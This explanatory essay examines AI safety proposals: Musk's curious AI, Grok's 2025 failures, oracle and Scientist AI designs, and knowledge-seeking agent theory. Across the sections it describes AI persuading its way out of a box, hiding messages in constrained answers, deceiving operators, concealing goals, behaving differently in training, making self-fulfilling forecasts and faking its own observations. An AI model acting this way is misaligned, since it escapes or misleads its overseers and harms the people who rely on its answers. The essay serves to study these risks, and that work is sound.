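Defenders of the plan have a good answer to Alexander's point about simulations. Some systems can't be predicted by anything much simpler than themselves, so the only way to find out what they will do is to let them do it. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere, yet they can't forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. A simulation of a scanned humanity would probably drift from the real one in the same way. It would produce a plausible history, but the AI still wouldn't know what the actual people would have done.

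The same point partly answers the worry that a curious AI would lose interest in people. An observer may learn little more from caged rats after a few months, but a civilisation keeps inventing things, and each invention changes what it does next. Dissection would also destroy what the AI wants to observe, and heavy interference would spoil the data, so an AI with this interest would have a reason to keep its distance.

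All of this assumes that the AI wants to know what this particular civilisation will do. An AI that wants general laws of intelligent life could learn them from simulations that drift from the real course of events, just as climate scientists learn about climate from models that get next month's weather wrong. Which kind of knowledge a curious AI would want depends on how its makers defined curiosity. Musk's mission statement doesn't settle this, though "understanding the universe" sounds more like a search for general laws.

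A civilisation can be surprising without its members being happy, since wars and famines are full of surprises. An AI also wouldn't need to keep everyone alive to learn about humanity. A well-drawn sample of about 1,000 people is enough to estimate a country's opinions to within about three percentage points, almost regardless of the country's size. Societies are harder to sample than opinions, since a village won't build a space programme, but an AI could probably get most of the knowledge it was seeking from far fewer than eight billion people. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that a curious AI would keep a human population going somewhere, but much less reason to expect the age of plenty that Musk promises, and hardly any reason to expect that it would protect any particular person alive now.

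The case for sparing people is strongest when the AI is unsure what it will want to know later and when keeping them uses almost none of its resources. Musk raises the relevant considerations but doesn't weigh them against each other. Theorists have studied mathematically how they balance for an agent that values only information.

### Getting curiosity into the machine

Alexander's other objection is that nobody could build a maximally curious AI, even if everyone agreed it would be safe. The obstacle is goal misgeneralisation. Many different goals would earn the same rewards in training, and the developers can't tell which one the AI has learned.

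Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI for everything it does that looks curious. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and could forbid people to have children because they would complicate the picture. Or it might equate interest with complexity, and could prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex. In training, all of these goals would look like curiosity. Alexander says the problem is no worse for xAI than for other companies.

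He does think that a near miss would be unusually bad when the goal is curiosity, because several similar goals involve vivisection. Developers would also get less practice with a curious AI. Companies can sell an AI that follows orders and find its faults as millions of people use it for office work. A very curious AI is less useful in an office, so its makers would have less experience to draw on by the time it mattered.

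Musk answered Patel that training an AI against the physical world should make it seek the truth, because an AI that designs rockets has to get the physics right or the rocket blows up. Patel replied that Soviet and Nazi physicists also got their physics right. An AI could understand how an engine works and still tell the engineers something false about it, particularly if it earned its reward by convincing them. Musk agreed that developers need better ways to look inside an AI and find where its reasoning went wrong. He praised Anthropic's work on this and called the problem solvable. But testing against physics can only show that an AI knows the truth about physical things, and the plan depends on the AI wanting to know about people.

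### What happened with Grok

Musk presents Grok as a truth-seeking AI, so its failures in 2025 have become part of this debate. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of each user's message. xAI then began publishing its prompts.

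The worst episode came in July. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It recounts that Grok had instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. In its apology, xAI blamed an update that had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. It said that the fault lay outside the language model itself. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". But after trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, he also complained that the cause lay in the underlying model.

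That July, users also noticed that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on controversial subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI fixed this by instructing the model not to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the MechaHitler episode as confirming their claim that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If xAI's account is right, Grok was following instructions to copy the people it was talking to, and following bad instructions too well is a different fault from learning the wrong goal. As Patel pointed out to Musk, most of the computing in training goes into rewarding models for solving problems. The behavior of a model trained that way, with a line about truth added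 to its prompt, is little evidence of what would happen if developers succeeded in training an AI to be curious, and it can't show whether a curious superintelligence would spare people.

The searches for Musk's opinions are better evidence for Alexander's objection. xAI wanted a model that reached its own well-founded views, but on some questions the model tried to agree with Musk, which nobody had asked it to do. On most subjects, this model and the one xAI wanted would have looked the same. Users noticed the problem within days because they could see what the model was searching for.

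A defender can reasonably say that these were ordinary bugs and that xAI fixed them quickly, as a software company should. That defense works for a chatbot, whose makers can rewrite its instructions overnight, but not for the AI that Musk has in mind, because he doesn't think people would be in charge of it.

Musk's remarks also suggest that he doesn't rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to "expand human consciousness", and he told The Economist that people should try to make sure that AI cares about humanity. Both are sensible, but they are moral instructions, so they bring back the question of whose morality an AI should have. Alexander argues that the original plan raises the same question, because by choosing curiosity, Musk is still choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and he couldn't undo that choice.

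Alexander's alternative is to start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and still tell it to stop if it started cutting people up. Musk's reply is, in effect, that the order to stop will not work for long. He told Patel that it would be foolish to expect people to control AIs with a million times their combined intelligence. If that is true, the goal has to be right the first time, and what happened with Grok gives little reason to expect that. Mowshowitz gives Musk credit for admitting that people would lose control, but adds that he is building such an AI anyway. Musk told The Economist that he could see no way to stop AI, so he had decided to join in. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that people could still press for an international ban on superintelligence.

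## The argument that an AI that only answers questions is safe

The knowledge-seeking AIs discussed so far act on the world to learn about it, and the dispute is over what they would do to people in the process. A more cautious proposal is to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and leave all the acting to people. In the lake example, an oracle would have no way to take over a power station. Supporters hope to get most of the benefits of a very capable AI without giving it control of anything.

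### From a sealed box to Scientist AI

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the proposal in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons to prefer oracles to AIs that act. A system sealed in a box with only a text channel can escape only by persuading people. People can also agree more easily on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. That avoids a problem with Musk's plan, in which somebody has to choose the AI's values for everyone.

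The companion paper still doesn't consider a boxed AI safe, mainly because it could persuade people to let it out. Yudkowsky once played a boxed AI against opponents who stood to win $10 if they didn't let him out, and he persuaded three of the five to release him. A superintelligent oracle would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. It could also give people a wonderful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

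The paper therefore recommends further precautions. Operators could reset the oracle after every answer to prevent some kinds of long-term plan. They could check a random sample of its answers, chosen only after it had answered, so that it couldn't tell which ones would be checked. They could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. These precautions are meant to contain an oracle that may want to escape. The paper expects more progress from work on the oracle's motivation, so that it would have no reason to try to escape.

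In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without having any goals in it. That June, he launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop it, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the group's fullest account of the design so far. It proposes containing the system during training, rather than containing a superintelligence that already exists, and training it in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

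### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 proposal combines a model that produces explanations of the data with an inference machine that uses them to give probabilities for answers. Suppose fish are dying in the lake, and the authority asks whether more will die this week. The model might suggest low oxygen, toxic algae or a chemical spill. The inference machine might give these explanations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and estimate the chance of more deaths under each at 80%, 50% and 10%. The answer is the weighted average, 64%. The authority can also see which explanations the answer depends on.

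In the 2026 version, a "predictor" gives the probabilities, and an "explainer" proposes statements that might bear on the question. The predictor, rather than the explainer, assigns each statement a probability of being true. The predictor can also answer without the explainer, which is faster but less reliable.

Bengio's group blames unwanted goals in today's systems on the way companies train them. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, including that of people who lie, scheme and fear death. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to influence people. Scientist AI, the system the group proposes, would be trained without either method.

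To avoid imitation, the group would relabel the training data. A program would turn most text into records of who said what and when, and would state as fact only things like direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the output of computations. In one of the group's examples, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor should give the claim itself a probability near zero, because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. In training, the predictor has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and the truth of a claim is always one of the candidate explanations. It would then treat a sentence such as "I don't want to be shut down" as evidence about the writer instead of copying it.

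To avoid rewarding influence, the group would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that results from its answers, a rule they call consequence invariance. Developers couldn't even compare two saved versions of the predictor by the accuracy of their published forecasts and keep the better one. They could still add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The predictor may also forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training never favours a version because of those effects.

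Any action the system takes would come from separate code, called a scaffold, which people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor estimates the likely consequences. A guardrail then blocks proposals that are too risky. The guardrail can also check answers before anyone sees them.

This design is still a proposal. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the relabelling program but don't provide a finished one, and they leave most of the testing to future work. They would not start from an existing language model, although they think experiments that retrain one in this way could provide some evidence. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design, and a study of ordinary language models that is relevant to how far developers can trust what they see in training.

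### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

Even an oracle with no goals affects the world when people read its answers. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If the forecast is low, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is high, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be accurate once published. A forecast of 50% would be wrong whether depositors treated it as low or high.

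Two forecasts of a bank's failure can both be accurate and still get different scores. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. If the oracle announces 5%, the bank fails 5% of the time, for a score of 0.95², or 0.9025, and survives 95% of the time, for a score of 0.05², or 0.0025. The expected score is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. If the oracle announces 99%, the bank fails 99% of the time, and the expected score is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. An oracle trained to minimise its score on published forecasts would therefore do better by announcing 99% and causing the failure.

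The expected score is best when the outcome is nearly certain, whether the bank fails or survives, and a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict than one that will probably be fine. If a low forecast left the bank with only a 0.5% chance of failing, the expected score would be about 0.005, and the low forecast would score better than the high one.

Economists and philosophers debated predictions like these long before AI. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that if people's reactions change smoothly with a forecast, some forecast will stay true after it is published. Without that condition, there may be no such forecast. For example, if a rescuer steps in only when the oracle forecasts a chance of failure above 50%, and cuts that chance from 60% to 20%, every number the oracle could publish is wrong.

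Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger is having several accurate forecasts to choose from. People consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, so influence isn't a fault. But when forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate, the question doesn't determine which to announce, and the system could steer events through whatever rule it uses to choose. Removing the Brier score from training would remove the incentive to announce 99%, but the system would still have to choose.

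### Repairs and their costs

The best-known fix is the counterfactual oracle. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, describes an oracle whose answers are occasionally sealed at random so that nobody reads them. An automatic process later scores only the sealed answers by comparing them with what happened. Since the oracle gains nothing from answers that people read, it has no reason to manipulate its readers, and its best strategy is to answer every question as though nobody will see the answer. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when there is no forecast, the oracle's best answer is 5%.

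This makes learning slow. If the device seals one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets one score for every hundred questions, and the people who asked the sealed question go without an answer. Heitzig's deeper objection is that anyone reading the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false. In the rescuer's case, the oracle would give 60%, although the true chance after publication is 20%. Counterfactual answers work well as warnings but can be badly wrong as forecasts. The rescuer needs the 60%, because it shows what to expect if nobody steps in, while a depositor deciding whether to withdraw needs the 20%.

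Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people have written in advance. An oracle that picks one of eight treatments for the lake's algae can't propose a ninth or argue for its own release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar suggestion, that the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but warns that the protection weakens as people ask more questions. Ten such answers can form 59,049 sequences, which is enough to carry a short hidden message.

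Short lists of answers are useful only when people can think of the good answers themselves and check that every answer on the list is harmless. They do not help with the bank, because even the shortest useful list, containing only 5% and 99%, includes the dangerous forecast.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the system will have a goal but limit it to maximising reward within the current episode. In their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), the AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator presses the button to open the door, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The AI can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximise,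 so taking over the world would gain it nothing.

The mathematics is complicated because the AI has to learn how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that would later change that number. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true model does. Under this assumption, they prove that the AI will almost certainly settle on harmless models eventually if the penalty on memory is strong enough. The proof doesn't limit how long that takes, so the AI could still be dangerous before then.

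Nobody could run BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. Another problem is that the operator has to give the rewards before the door opens, when nobody yet knows whether the bank will fail. This removes the incentive to cause a failure, but it means the AI earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal and become better judges over time. They don't regard deceiving the operator as a dangerous failure. A disproof with a hidden gap wouldn't be dangerous, but a convincing and wrong treatment for the algae could poison a town's water before anyone found the mistake.

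Heitzig's own solution is for the oracle to answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Whichever of these values people act on, the resulting probability must still be in the set. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists and proposes that the oracle report it, which leaves the system no choice over its answer.

In the bank example, the rule starts from what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. If depositors would stay calm and the bank would have a 5% chance of failing, the oracle answers 5%, because announcing that figure changes nothing. But if depositors would take the oracle's silence as bad news and start a run, the same rule would give 99%. The rule leaves the oracle no choice in either case, but it can still produce the answer that destroys the bank.

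Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks the oracle for her startup's chance of success. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle announced them. In one worked version, her chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%, so it leaves out 80% and 90%. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every forecast that would come true, which gives a range from 10% to 90%. This range treats all the possibilities alike but gives the founder almost no information. Someone has to choose between the smallest set and the variant before the oracle can use either. Both also rely on predicting how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, which is hard to learn because only published answers get tested.

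Scientist AI handles the bank example in its scaffold. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the system forecast a world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, which has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle. In 2026, they switched to forecasts that account for the effects of their own publication. The predictor works out what would follow from announcing each number, and the scaffold uses rules people wrote in advance to choose among the forecasts that would come true. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which is 5% in this example.

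As a second check, the guardrail compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the system publishes an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing when the system publishes nothing, its log-odds of failure are about −2.9. Announcing a 99% chance of failure would raise them to about 4.6. The increase of 7.5 would exceed any sensible limit, so the guardrail would block the forecast. This check relies on withholding an answer being the safe option, which Bengio and colleagues state as an assumption. If depositors would panic when a regular forecast failed to appear, the guardrail would need a different rule.

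The scaffold's handling of the bank seems the most practical of these repairs, because it keeps the forecast accurate for its readers and avoids the run. But it lets people's judgement of what counts as harm decide which of two true answers the public hears. Most people would accept that for a bank, but fewer would for an election, where the candidates' supporters disagree about which outcome is harmful. In 2025, Bengio's group suggested withholding forecasts that would influence elections.

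### Could goals emerge in training?

These repairs are of little use if training turns the predictor into an agent that hides its goals. An oracle might acquire goals even if nobody rewarded it for affecting the world, and a 2020 experiment showed one way this can happen.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, studies programs that can change the data they will see later. In one simple test, a program could give up some reward now to make its next step more rewarding. The designers set the program to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should never have made the trade. But when they trained a group of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, some learned to make it. Programs that made the trade scored better later, so the selection process kept them. On a simulated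 news site, a system that predicted what users would click on also gained accuracy by changing which users visited and what they liked.

The programs were far simpler than an oracle, but the experiment shows why the ban on comparing saved versions by their later accuracy matters. Choosing the version whose published forecasts proved most accurate is the same kind of selection, and in the bank example it would favour a version that forecasts 99%. Krueger and colleagues found that moving the programs between environments, so that they didn't benefit from changes they had made themselves, reduced the problem. Bengio's group goes further and bans the selection altogether. The ban would be hard to keep in practice, because a company that updates its product every few months will naturally look at which version did best with customers, and that comparison is enough to break the rule.

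Even if developers obey the rule perfectly, training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this. They group the predictors that training could produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

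The proof takes a few lines once C and R are given, so the argument depends on whether both are small. The paper illustrates why R might be small with a predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful messages as safe. If the chance of a predictor making any given one of these mistakes were one in a hundred, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

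The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are independent, which Bengio and colleagues say they use only for illustration. Unrelated mistakes would almost never line up in this way, but a hidden goal would line them up at once, just as a dishonest inspector can pass 10,000 faulty parts for one reason. The calculation doesn't estimate how often a predictor contains something like a hidden goal, which is the relevant number. Bengio and colleagues reply that training gives no signal pointing towards such predictors, so it would find one only by accident. They also expect that a hidden goal would show up in the explainer's statements or lower the predictor's score. These arguments give good reason to think Scientist AI would be safer than a system that learns from rewards for outcomes, but much weaker reason to believe any particular figure for the risk. Nobody can calculate C or R for a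 real system, and Bengio and colleagues accept that tests could show R to be large but could never confirm that it is small.

The argument also has a gap that better training wouldn't close. The predictor might hold beliefs that it can't express in the statements it gives people, and the group says its design only partly solves this problem. The problem would be worse if a system did have accurate prediction as its final goal, since it might prefer to isolate itself with data that are easy to predict. Yudkowsky's objection that finding good answers already means choosing what to look for applies to the explainer, which decides which statements are worth considering.

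LawZero's study of ordinary language models gives a small additional reason for caution. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal numbers of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read a particular sentence, either by blanking out some of the numbers or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models could easily tell, often without a single mistake. Developers sometimes blank out numbers in this way during training, so a model might be able to notice when it is in training and behave differently at other times. The study doesn't show that any model does this, but if a predictor could, its good behaviour in training would be less reassuring.

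### People act on the answers

An oracle with no goals at all can also do harm, because people carry out its suggestions. If the authority asked the lake oracle for the cheapest way to get an exact fish count, the correct answer might be to poison the bay. The oracle wouldn't have lied or tried to influence anyone, and a person would do the poisoning.

Supporters can reply that this is an improvement. The authority can ask what the poison would do to the swimmers, and an honest oracle will tell it. Nothing happens until somebody decides to act on the answer, which gives people time to object. This works for the fish count because everyone understands what poison is. It works less well for the design of a new drug or a new AI, where a very capable oracle would be most valuable. People would often be following advice they couldn't check, and their approval would show little more than their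 trust in the oracle.

The guardrail should catch some of these cases by withholding answers that raise the chance of a specified harm, but designers have to define that harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They argue that theirs doesn't need to be that good, because the predictor isn't trying to get around it. That is fair if the predictor has no goals, but its users do, and someone determined to build a weapon will look for questions that the guardrail lets through. The 2026 paper's safety argument excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes that the predictor makes because it lacks data.

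Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.01, and the chance of disaster starts at one in a million. A thousand answers could then raise the log-odds by almost 10, bringing the chance to about 2%. The paper acknowledges that a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the total, and suggests a fixed budget of risk for the system to spread over its answers. This would work only if designers could specify how the risks of different answers combine.

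The companion paper to *Thinking Inside the Box* treats persuasion as the greatest danger, and a predictor without goals would protect against it better than any box could. When Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, he talked his way out because he was trying to. A system that isn't trying to get out has no reason to flatter its operators or make its answers more convincing than the evidence justifies. Its mistakes could still persuade people of false things, but they wouldn't all favor the same outcome. An oracle's safety therefore depends much more on whether training has kept it free of goals than on how strong its box is.

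### Agents are more useful

The practical objection is that companies will build agents anyway, because agents do more of the work. With an oracle, the lake authority's staff would have to run the boat, buy the tests and type in the results, and the oracle would do nothing between questions. An agent can do all this itself, at night and at a fraction of the price. It may also get better answers, since it can decide what to measure next.

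Bengio rejects the idea that people need agents to benefit from AI, which he called a false choice in TIME. His group argues that a Scientist AI could help to design experiments without being an agent. It would estimate the probable results of each possible experiment under each explanation, and scientists would run the one that best distinguishes between the explanations. This would provide much of a research agent's value, but not its labour, which is what companies are paying for. OpenAI and Google have invested heavily in agents. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading AI companies continue to bet on agents, under pressure for quick profits and lower costs.

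Bengio's answer is to let companies keep their agents and use Scientist AI as a guardrail. This would be much easier to adopt than a ban on agents, but he told The Guardian, as TRT World reports, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero's original $30 million wouldn't pay for a system on the scale of the most capable ones, so the plan was to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund one.

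Another risk is that the oracle becomes part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold can combine their predictor with an untrusted agent, and that the whole system may then be an agent even if the predictor is not. Someone could write a few lines of code that ask an oracle "What should I do next to reach this goal?", carry out the answer and ask again. The oracle would supply the intelligence, while the code kept the system working toward the goal. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such larger systems, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as the organisation's current work.

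The code could include a rule that the guardrail must approve every step, and people could inspect it, which they can't do with goals inside a neural network. That is a real advantage over the agents companies sell today. But the design doesn't require anyone to include the rule, and leaving it out would make the agent faster and less likely to refuse. Bengio has said that the technical work needs strong governance alongside it. By November 2026, he was also urging companies, governments and the employees of AI labs to stop developing ever more capable systems, as he did in an interview with CBS News.

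## What mathematical models of knowledge-seeking agents show

Musk expects a curious AI to spare people because they are interesting. His critics answer that scientists find fruit flies interesting and still experiment on them. No existing machine values only information, so nobody can settle the disagreement by observing one. But theorists have defined such an agent precisely enough to calculate what it would do in simple worlds.

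### Two ways to measure learning

The agent that Orseau defined in 2011 starts by assigning a probability to each world it might be in, including every world that a computer program could generate without randomness. Worlds generated by shorter programs get higher probabilities. In each world, an action leads to one definite observation, so whatever the agent sees rules out all the worlds where it would have seen something else. Observations that the agent thought unlikely rule out worlds with more total probability than observations it expected, so the agent looks for unlikely ones.

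Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call this agent Shannon-KSA. KSA stands for "knowledge-seeking agent", and Claude Shannon founded information theory. The agent picks the action with the highest entropy, which measures how unsure the agent is about what it will see:

S(a) = −Σₒ P(o | a) · log₂ P(o | a)

Here a is an action, o is a possible observation, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing o if it takes action a. The sum Σₒ is over all possible observations, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. S(a) is zero when the agent is certain what it will see.

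KL-KSA, the successor that Orseau and colleagues defined in 2013, picks the action with the highest expected information gain. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, whose formula measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

G(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · Σₕ P(h | a, o) · log₂ [ P(h | a, o) / P(h) ]

The symbol h stands for one of the worlds on the agent's list. P(h) is the probability the agent gave that world beforehand, and P(h | a, o) is its probability after the agent takes action a and sees o. The fraction in square brackets is the factor by which the observation made that world more or less probable. The inner sum averages the logarithm of this factor over all the worlds, and the outer sum averages the result over everything the agent might see. To plan ahead, the agent replaces a with a plan and o with the series of observations that might follow.

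Suppose the agent is about to toss a coin that it knows to be fair. Heads and tails each have a probability of one half, so the entropy of the toss is 1 bit. But every world on the agent's list contains the same fair coin, so neither result changes the probability of any world. The fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the information gain is 0 bits.

Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The agent expects heads with a probability of 75%, so the entropy is about 0.81 bits. The expected information gain is about 0.31 bits, because tails would prove that the coin is fair and heads would make a two-headed coin more likely. The other 0.5 bits are noise, since the coin has a one-in-two chance of being fair and a fair toss has 1 bit of entropy. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, makes the same distinction in general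 between uncertainty about which world the agent is in and randomness in that world. Orseau's 2011 agent did not separate the two.

### Stuck in front of the television

If one of the sensors at the lake breaks and starts sending 200 random zeros and ones every second, Shannon-KSA counts that as 200 bits of information a second, more than it can get from anything else at the lake. It would leave the boat at the dock and read static. KL-KSA would have no reason to keep reading the sensor once it was sure that the sensor was broken.

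Aslanides and colleagues found this difference in a maze of 100 squares, one of which held a dispenser that gave a reward at random, three times out of four on average. In one set of runs, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once Shannon-KSA had found it, the random rewards were the only surprises left, so it stayed there. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. In another set of runs, the agents also had to discover the layout. KL-KSA, which does not seek rewards, continued past the dispenser and explored considerably more of the maze than Shannon-KSA did.

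Engineers met the same problem with curiosity training. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Schmidhuber first used a program's prediction errors as its reward. Random surroundings produce errors that never go away, so he soon proposed rewarding only errors that shrink with practice.

Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the problem with a simulated television. They trained programs to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. Programs rewarded only at the goal never found it, while those that also earned a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the programs a button that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs reached the goal consistently after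 long training. One of the two curiosity rewards was designed to ignore anything the program can't influence. It would have ignored a television that changed channels by itself, but not this one, which the program controlled.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test grid of 900 squares, half of which show a new random pattern of 200 binary pixels at every visit. Even a perfect model can only predict 0.5 for each pixel, so its error on the whole pattern stays at √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. A program rewarded for its prediction error therefore keeps getting about 7 points for every visit to these squares, but gets nothing from the other squares once it has learned them.

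Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids this, at least in principle. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict what comes next and another to predict how wrong the first network was before its latest update. The reward is the predicted earlier error minus the current error. Static gives no reward because the first network never gets better at predicting it. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. A large reward could still come with a small gain. They also describe the noisy television as an open problem, 34 years after Schmidhuber's first remedy.

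### Traps and faked observations

Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA eventually learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that a learner that starts with the same kind of list but doesn't seek knowledge generally learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. Such an AI could take water samples from a lake for a century without finding out what a net would do, while KL-KSA would eventually learn what netting, draining or poisoning would do to the lake.

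The theorem describes what the agent will eventually know, however it finds out. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn what the poison does without using it and harming the fish, because trying the poison may be the quickest way to learn.

KL-KSA also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, such as a place where the agent would see the same things forever, whatever it did. In his interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau compared KL-KSA with an agent whose goal is to predict its future correctly. That agent might jump into a trap on purpose, because all its predictions would come true there. KL-KSA gives the trap no value, because it would never learn anything again. However, avoiding traps protects only the agent, and a dead lake isn't a trap for the lake AI if it can drive to another lake.

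How a knowledge-seeking agent treats the end of its world depends on the exact formula it uses to value information. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent that cares only about its next observation can take one of two actions. One ends the world nine times out of ten and otherwise reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The other ends the world half the time and reveals nothing. An agent using the plain entropy formula picks the uninformative action, because the formula counts uncertainty about whether the world will continue as something to learn. Leike and Hutter's correction counts only the cases in which the world continues and rescales their probabilities. The corrected agent picks the informative action, even though it will probably end the world.

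Orseau originally argued for seeking knowledge on the grounds that an agent can't fake knowledge. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) develops this argument with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to show anything.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it does so by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to having such a box, where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, any probability above two thirds is enough. A goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the goal achieved, if that is quicker than achieving it. A prediction-seeking agent programs it to show something monotonous. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for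 the box, so at the lake it would send out the boat, whereas the reward-seeking agent would forge praise from the anglers.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for building general AI. They present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its world, and shows only that it won't consistently use the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. This conclusion concerns the agent's reliability, not its side effects. An agent that can't satisfy itself with fake observations of a lake has to keep interacting with the real one, which could affect the fish.

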